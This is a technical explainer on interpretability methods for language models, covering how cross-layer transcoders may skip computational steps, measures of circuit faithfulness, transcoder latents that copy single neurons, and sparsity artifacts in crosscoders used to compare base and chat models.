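The sparsity penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues includes the length of the vector formed by joining a latent's decoder directions end to end. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If two separate latents each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 2. For ten layers, the total is about 3.16 with one latent and 10 with ten separate latents. So once a latent is active in an early layer, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty.

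Their full penalty also passes each latent's cost through the function tanh, which levels off at 1 for large values and so approximates a count:

penalty = λ × sum over latents of tanh(c × decoder length × strength)

The table compares several penalties for latents with strength 1, taking λ = c = 1.

| Penalty | One latent writing to two layers | Two latents writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
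| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Length of the joined vector | 1.41 | 2 |
| tanh of that length | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| Sum of the separate lengths | 2 | 2 |
| tanh of that sum | 0.96 | 1.52 |

Summing the separate lengths removes the advantage only if the penalty has no tanh. TopK has no penalty. It limits only the number of active latents, so additional decoder directions don't count toward the limit.

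Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had already compared the two ways of measuring decoder length. They used the sum in their experiments, but noted that the joined vector better balances reconstruction error against the total number of active latents across all layers. The property that makes a CLT efficient can also reward it for skipping steps.

The number of latents needed limits this shortcut. An expression with k XORs instead of two has 2ᵏ combinations that make it true, and the shortcut needs a latent for each. The two-step circuit needs only 2k + 1 neurons. With ten XORs, the shortcut needs 1,024 latents and the circuit needs 21 neurons. Only one of those latents would be active at a time, so a sparsity penalty would hardly discourage the shortcut, but a dictionary of limited size might not have room for them all. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible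 for much of what a real language model computes.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with about 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer's L0 was often more than three times that of later layers. In the PLTs, L0 was similar across layers, so the activations don't seem to require more latents in the first layer.

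They also measured which layers' latents contribute to the most likely next token in Gemma-2-2B, using public transcoders and several dozen prompts. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with PLTs, but nearly all came from the first two layers with the CLT. This second result is weaker evidence, because a CLT latent counts toward the layer where it reads, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes 20 layers later. Correctly merging a feature that persists across many layers into one early latent would also shift the contributions toward the first layers.

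Results from a larger model support only part of this account. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The method fixes a total of 360 active latents per token and lets training distribute them.

| Layer | Average active latents |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 14.36 (the highest) |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The first layers are easy to reconstruct, so 13.8 latents in layer 3 is more than their error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues explain this by citing Lange and colleagues, who argue that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the number of latents peaks in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. A JumpReLU CLT on the same model peaked in the same layer. The heavy concentration in GPT-2's first layer is therefore not a general property of CLTs.

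The most detailed case concerns the MIT License, a software license that appears in many documents. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, Lange and colleagues found two groups of latents behind this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. They interpret this as general grammar with some memorization on top. In the CLT graph, the latents that promote "sell" connect mainly to latents in the first two layers. Most of these early latents respond to particular tokens or are active everywhere, so the computation looks like pure memorization.

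The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list latents, so they checked whether these latents also respond to verb lists outside the license. The latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Negative steering of the latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and, in an invented license, produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

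These tests show that the verb-list latents respond to a general pattern and can influence the model's output, but not which explanation of the license text is right. As Lange and colleagues say, the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the PLTs would have added an intermediate step that the model doesn't perform. Olah's toy model also predicts that latents will memorize repeated text such as a license, whether or not the language model memorized it.

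Arithmetic is another case where transcoders find lookup tables. Previous research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover this structure and instead contain latents for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They also describe a study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some of its CLT latents were active only when the first year ended in a number near 11. They think training for sparsity probably made these latents so narrow.

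Sparsity is only one reason for narrow latents. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single neuron or latent that adds up contributions from two numbers can't detect a sum in general. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So the model also needs an intermediate step for addition, though not necessarily a lookup table.

### Objections and possible remedies

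In an online discussion of the study by Lange and colleagues, one reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the toy model give different outputs, and suggested values other than +1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange found the test interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every input even though their circuits differ.

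The toy model illustrates Lange's point. The sum of the four lookup latents described above gives the correct i for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, and fails only on inputs outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the model gives i = 1 and the lookup latents give 0. The trained CLT may use different weights and fail sooner. Still, a test on fractional inputs could miss the difference in mechanism, while deleting e reveals it.

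Another reader thought a faithful CLT with only one layer of latents should be possible for this task, and questioned whether the license example showed anything beyond a single missing latent. Lange replied that a one-layer circuit can't be faithful to a two-step computation, however well it reconstructs the outputs. He argued that the missing latent in the license example illustrates the problem, because the loss rewards leaving out middle-layer latents. The calculation with decoder lengths shows that this incentive exists, but one example can't establish how often it leads a CLT to omit something the model uses. Lange said that more case studies were under way.

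Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to change the penalty so that it sums the separate decoder lengths. One latent writing to two layers would then be penalized as much as two latents. They had not tried this, but a reader who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 this way reported little change in how L0 varied between layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, since it gives one latent a smaller penalty than two even when the lengths are summed.

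They also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A CLT could still skip steps within a window, and narrower windows probably make the fit worse. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues restricted crosscoder latents to windows of different widths, the loss changed steadily with width between the single-layer and all-layer results, and no narrow window kept most of the benefit of using all layers.

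## Testing a transcoder circuit against the original model

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs using different steps than the MLP does, so a good fit doesn't show that its circuits are right. Researchers use five main measures to compare transcoders and their circuits with the original model.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | An MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction | Whether the missing part matters to later layers |
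| KL divergence | The output probabilities of the original model and the replacement model | Whether both models reach the output by the same steps |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output from the prompt and from error terms | Whether the paths exist in the original model |
| Completeness score | Each node's input from error terms and from everything else | Errors that accumulate along a path |
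| Perturbation | Predicted and actual effects of changing a latent | Errors in the size of effects, and paths nobody tested |

### The full and the local replacement model

Researchers calculate FVU separately for each layer and give the transcoder the MLP's real input. In the full replacement model, each transcoder instead receives activations that earlier transcoders have distorted, so errors can accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had a reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, but its replacement model matched only half of the original 18-layer model's next tokens in a test that left out the easiest predictions.

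Researchers trace circuits in the local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's error terms back. On the chosen prompt, its output matches the original model's however bad the transcoder is. For example, if a transcoder always outputs zero, the error term equals the MLP's whole output, so the match is perfect even though the transcoder has no active latents and explains nothing. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

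In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how much the error terms contribute in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images in four steps. When they replaced 32 of its MLPs with transcoders, the final output had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original model's output. With the error terms added back, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.00. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because they replaced the MLPs at all four steps in the first test but at only one step in the second.

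In an attribution graph, an error term is a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace a path back past it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a request for malware written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph doesn't show how the model recognized the request.

Researchers faced the same problem before they used transcoders to trace circuits. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents and error terms in Pythia-70M to study how it chooses between singular and plural verbs. To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

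faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) ÷ (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, and m_empty is that preference when every component is set to its average. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 in the empty circuit and 3 in the chosen circuit, the faithfulness is 0.5.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But some of the nodes in the smaller circuits were error terms, each a whole vector rather than a single latent. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those for MLPs and attention did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with another method of selecting nodes.

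The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail covered phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They used a strict cutoff to keep the circuit manageable, which left it with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The better scores in their wider evaluation therefore don't apply to the circuit they explained.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Attribution graphs allow a more detailed measure of how much the error nodes contribute. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, and the remaining influence starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by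 the node's influence on the output.

Suppose a graph is a single chain from one token to the output, and every node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node.

| Latents in the chain | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 | 0.80 |

The transcoders are equally accurate at each step, but the longer chain has a lower replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar pattern for one of their prompts. Completeness was 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with PLTs, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. CLT graphs have shorter paths, which probably explains part of the gap. If a CLT skips a step that the model performs, its replacement score can rise even though the circuit has become less faithful.

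Completeness can stay high when the transcoder no longer fits the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights and kept using the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about similar, unedited facts.

Both scores use absolute values. If a latent receives +3 from other latents, and +1 and −1 from two error nodes, the errors cancel but still count as 40% of its input.

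A graph can also score highly while leaving out the important step, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph for its answer, "B", mainly shows a latent that responds to text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right date, which seems to depend on attention. Such a graph could still have few error nodes.

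Pruning a graph also changes its completeness score, so anyone who interprets a pruned graph should report the score for that graph. For one acronym prompt, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and lowered completeness to 0.70.

### Comparing transcoders at equal L0

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four activation rules for CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, using attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts. Per-Layer TopK keeps 10 latents in each layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the same total but lets the number vary by layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also selects latents across all the tokens in a batch during training. The L0 values below are totals over all layers.

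| Activation rule | L0 | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU has the worst FVU but ranks second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its 452 active latents, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. They had aimed for 360, but the sparsity penalty became too weak as L0 approached the target. A JumpReLU CLT with 360 active latents would test their explanation.

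The difference in L0 is large enough to hide a real difference between designs. In the paper's experiments with Cross-Layer TopK, FVU was proportional to L0 to the power of −0.13. By that formula, going from 360 to 452 active latents would lower FVU by about 3% of its value. Switching from Per-Layer to Cross-Layer TopK, the one comparison in the table with matched L0, lowered it by only 2%. That switch also raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

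### Repeating a perturbation in the original model

The last step of circuit tracing, intervening on latents, has to use the original model. Mazur and colleagues explain that the graph describes the local replacement model, so the results of perturbing that model would agree with the graph by definition.

Some predictions are almost certain to succeed even in the original model. Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C → "Austin". The edge from A to B depends on A's decoder directions, B's encoder weights and the attention patterns. If a researcher keeps the attention patterns fixed and reduces A, B's encoder value falls by nearly the amount predicted from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard only the later effects, on C and on the word "Austin", as a real test.

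In one such test, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. The researchers reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the latents for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5, but left the latents for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The experiment supports the claim that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size on separate paths, but the graph doesn't fully predict the answer.

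The researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they ran the case studies. They usually changed several latents at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often didn't change the answer, so they used negative multiples of the original strength. In the acronym example, reversing one latent at its normal strength had only a minor effect on the output, but reversing it at five times that strength had a clear effect. Experiments like these can confirm that an effect has the expected direction, but they hardly test its predicted size.

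Ameisen and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They ablated every latent in the graph and compared the resulting change in each later latent with the influence that the graph assigned to the ablated latent over the later one. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists, was 0.72. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on their image model and found average correlations of 0.68 for latents in the part that processes images and 0.55 for those in the part that processes text.

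A high rank correlation can occur even when the predicted effect sizes are far off. If the predicted effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the real ones are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 18. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats agreement and effect-size error as separate measures. In the image model, pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ more than tenfold in their real effects. Both research teams used absolute values, so their correlations wouldn't show when one latent excites another that the graph predicts it will suppress.

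Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the response's squared size. The differences grew over the following layers. Circuit claims about nearby layers therefore have better support than those about a long path to the output.

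Larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less accurate in direction and considerably less accurate in size. Choosing a transcoder by these scores could therefore favor one that predicts the effects of interventions less accurately.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what transcoders add to an MLP's own neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026. In most current open models, the activation of neuron i is a product:

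aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) × uᵢ

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are dot products of the MLP's input with two different weight vectors, and σ is a function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive for one kind of input and strongly negative for another, so the researchers treated each sign as a separate unit. They kept only the k strongest units on each token, as in a TopK transcoder.

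Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons selected by a simple threshold on every measure they tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. On Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than guessing a constant. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix to correct the neurons' combined output. This brought the neurons' KL divergence below the transcoders', but their FVU was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models.

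They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behavior. But the comparison favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly on KL divergence and did not give the transcoders a similar correction. Karvonen's results with SAEs suggest that brief fine-tuning on KL divergence could improve transcoders too. The ranking changes again under the replacement score. At an L0 between 10 and 100, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

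In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many latents were close copies of single neurons. A latent counted as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through each model, copies accounted for 38 to 83% of all latent activations, and for more than half in most cases. Copies are active more often than other latents, so they make up a smaller share of the dictionary than of the activations. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the latents and 64% of the activations. The first layers of that model had almost no copies.

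Copies still simplify the neurons they match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they were typically active only about a third as often as those neurons.

The latents that don't match a neuron look much less like parts of the original MLP. The table shows results for the same layer. The Jacobian row, which compares the derivatives of the transcoder and the MLP, comes from a public JumpReLU transcoder. The other rows come from TopK transcoders with about 260,000 latents.

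| Test | Neuron copies | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian | About 0.3 | About 0.05 |
| Share that recurs with another random seed | 89% | 3% |
| Median similarity of the encoder direction to its random starting value | About 0 | 0.48 |

The neuron copies alone match the Jacobian as closely as the full transcoder does. Enlarging the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million latents raised the number of repeatable latents only from 9,800 to 22,000. At the largest size, slightly fewer than half of the repeatable latents were neuron copies.

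Training may leave many of the other directions largely undetermined. When the researchers started the encoder at the neurons' directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoder similarity to some neuron exceeded 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore fit the same MLP equally well with very different latents.

The case against the other latents is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders. In the one checked, most active latents had moved far from their starting directions, and many latents recurred across JumpReLU runs without matching a neuron. The Jacobian also describes only the response to very small changes, and the study did not include a general perturbation test. In a preliminary check of two CLTs, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less closely, which fits the concern that CLTs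 skip steps.

One of the paper's case studies does include an intervention. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the contributions of the latents that copy those neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other latents in that layer had a strong effect on the answers.

Transcoders are far better than neurons at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". One study tested 1,500 common pairs. For each pair, it selected the latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated that unit most strongly. With a Gemma Scope transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, 75.6% of pairs appeared in that text, compared with almost none for neurons. But on 113 broader classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in all eight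 models.

The word-pair result depends heavily on the transcoder's training. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder recovered 21.7% of the pairs, a plain TopK transcoder 2.6%, and neurons 0.6%. The MLP may treat each pair as a unit, or sparse training may have created the latents, as it did in Olah's toy model.

Transcoders can also separate concepts that share neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, and each also responds to unrelated concepts. The transcoder's latents there combine two to four neurons, and some of these latents respond specifically to "red".

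## Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The choice of penalty can also affect claims about how two models differ. Researchers use crosscoders for model diffing, the search for internal changes between two versions of a model. Usually they compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so its changes should be easier to study than the whole model. Some of these changes are unwanted, such as a tendency to flatter users.

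### How a crosscoder labels a latent

On a given token, latent j has the same strength zⱼ for both models, but its decoder direction is bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

x̂_base = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₘbₘ

x̂_chat = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₘcₘ

and the original L1 loss is

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ × sum over latents of zⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

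The lengths of the directions are free here, because they carry the comparison. If fine-tuning added a concept, its latent should help reconstruct only the chat model, and the penalty should shrink bⱼ to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) ÷ the larger of ‖bⱼ‖ and ‖cⱼ‖)

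A relative norm of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long, and 1 means the base direction is zero. They label a latent chat-only if its relative norm is at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, and values up to 0.1 as base-only.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately because this pushes short directions to zero much harder than penalizing the length of the joined vector would. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the joined length only from 1.005 to 1. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, crosscoders that use the joined length don't produce exclusive latents.

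Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder with 1 million latents. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, and most of these had no obvious meaning, which was an early sign that something was wrong.

### Two artifacts of the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues found two ways for the L1 loss to make a concept look chat-only when the base model has it too. They call the first complete shrinkage. If a concept always has the same strength in each model, the loss splits into two single-latent problems, and the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the contribution in each model, as it does in an SAE. With λ = 1:

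| True strength, chat and base | True relative norm | Fitted strength, chat and base | Fitted relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0.63 | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.88 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.5 and 0 | 1.00 |

The last row shows complete shrinkage. The concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but the latent's base direction is zero, and the missing 0.4 units are in the base model's error term. In the second row, the base direction is nonzero, but shrinkage still moves the latent past the 0.9 cut-off.

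In the second artifact, latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction with strength 2. The concept is present in both models on eight tokens, only in the chat model on one token, and only in the base model on another. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. A smaller dictionary has only a chat latent and a base latent, and both are active on the eight tokens where both models represent the concept.

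| On each of the eight common tokens | Three-latent dictionary | Two-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the L1 penalty | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

Both dictionaries have the same L1 loss, and the second leaves room for another latent. But the second dictionary's "chat-only" latent represents a concept that is also present in the base model on eight of the nine tokens where the latent is active.

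BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch, should reduce both problems. It has no penalty that shortens the base direction. It also favors the three-latent dictionary because fewer of its latents are active, if there is room for the third latent.

### Two ratios that detect them

To find these artifacts in a trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues ask how much of each chat-only latent is present in the base model. They take the latent's contribution to the chat model, zⱼcⱼ, and find the multiple β that best fits a target y:

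β = the value that minimizes the average of ‖y − βzⱼcⱼ‖²

They do this for four targets and form two ratios:

error ratio = β for the base error ÷ β for the chat error

reconstruction ratio = β for the base reconstruction ÷ β for the chat reconstruction

Before fitting the errors, they take the latent's own contribution out of both reconstructions, so that it counts as part of the error.

In the complete-shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.5 units to the chat model. The base error contains 0.4 units of the concept, so β is 0.8. The chat error contains the full 1 unit, so β is 2. The shrinkage in zⱼ cancels in the error ratio, so 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 is the true ratio between the models. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on eight of the latent's nine tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 8/9.

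| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 0.89 |
| Concept found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In practice, the reconstruction ratio is rarely zero even for a chat-specific latent, because other latents' directions overlap with its own.

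### How many latents survive

An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

Most of the L1 latents fail the test, while most of the BatchTopK latents pass. The paper doesn't give exact totals at these cut-offs, but its rankings of individual latents allow an estimate. The 404th-lowest error ratio among the L1 latents is 0.197, so at most about 400 of the 3,176 (13%) pass. At least 125 of the 134 BatchTopK latents (93%) pass.

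A count with a single cut-off covers five pairs of models. Here a latent is false if its reconstruction ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: chat-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
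| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK avoids false latents only by finding no exclusive latents at all.

The relative norm also misses some latents. On Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labeled chat-only. The L1 crosscoder had 13 such latents.

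The L1 crosscoder also provides direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may really use those concepts differently. In others, the two latents were often active together, as in the two-latent dictionary above.

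Several later papers have moved away from the L1 penalty. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) chose BatchTopK because of these artifacts, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used it to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen. But the papers' labels for latents aren't always comparable. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* describes a model as dominating a latent when the model has more than half of the latent's total decoder length, whereas the 0.9 cut-off requires at least five-sixths. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the boundaries to the distribution of values in each comparison, so the same latent could be labeled shared in one comparison and exclusive in another.

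### Adding the latents to the base model

The ratios are still computed from the crosscoder's own latents, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

x′ = x_base + sum over chosen latents of zⱼcⱼ

They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The divergence with no latents added is the gap to close. They used 512 conversations and gave separate results for nine tokens near the start of each response, where the two models differ most.

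Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the early tokens. The figures were almost the same for both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the difference in behavior as the other one, but its relative norms don't show which latents are responsible.

To compare the selection rules, the researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. They ranked each set by relative norm or by the two ratios, then added either the top or bottom half.

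| Crosscoder | Ranked by relative norm | Ranked by the two ratios |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | The top half closed 50% of the early gap, the bottom half 6% | – |
| L1 | The top half did no better than the bottom half, or did worse | The top half nearly matched BatchTopK |

A researcher with an L1 crosscoder can thus still find the important latents, but needs the ratios to do it.

Only 134 of the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK result meet the chat-only cut-off, so the 50% applies to a much larger group than the chat-only latents. The formula also adds a latent's full chat contribution even when the base activation already contains part of it. Latents lower in the ranking have longer base directions, so adding them counts more of the concept twice. Some of the difference between 50% and 6% may come from this double counting.

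A simpler edit did about as well as the best half of the latents. The researchers used the chat model's activations only on template tokens (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) and the base model's activations everywhere else. This fits with their finding that 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens.

Individual latents had recognizable effects. One latent responds to requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added it at its maximum recorded strength to the question "How do I make cheese?", the chat model at first refused, citing safety. A latent for questions based on stereotypes worked best at five times its maximum, where it made the model warn about harmful stereotypes before explaining how to make cheese.

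### What BatchTopK does not fix

BatchTopK still favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

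This competition can also make exclusive latents harder to interpret. In the L1 crosscoders that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A toy model showed the same imbalance with 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features. When latents are scarce, a crosscoder seems to learn an exclusive latent only if it will be active often. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and gave them a lower penalty. Most exclusive latents then had a clear meaning. Exclusive latents were also often more active than shared ones in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder.

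The preference for shared latents matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with known narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that was active on related text and changed the trained behavior when used for steering. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five of the ten (the paper gives both figures for the same setting), and a version with reserved shared latents succeeded on six.

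Their own method succeeded on all ten. It adds a term for the difference between the models' activations, which only the non-shared latents can explain:

‖(x_tuned − x_base) − sum over non-shared latents of zⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The crosscoder also trains on responses written by each of the two models. Because the new loss term rewards finding differences, the researchers checked for false differences by comparing two identical copies of a model. For every non-shared latent, one copy's share of the decoder length was between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent looked exclusive to either copy.

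Replacing a crosscoder's single latents with blocks of several numbers can introduce new artifacts. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested such a crosscoder. On artificial data, the crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other, which makes two unrelated features look like one that both models share.

The crosscoder also leaves out much of the difference between the models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that its reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the KL gap, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. (The two need not sum to 100%, because KL divergence isn't additive.) They got better results by training an ordinary BatchTopK SAE directly on x_chat − x_base, where anything the models share cancels. The SAE's reconstruction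 closed 88% of the gap, and its error closed 30%. With only 2,304 latents, the reconstruction still closed 82%.

None of these measurements establishes that a concept is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The relative norm can't detect rotation, since two perpendicular directions of equal length have a relative norm of 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that counted as shared although their two directions were barely similar or even opposed. The chat model may also use an old concept in new contexts, which can produce a chat-only latent for a direction the base model already has.

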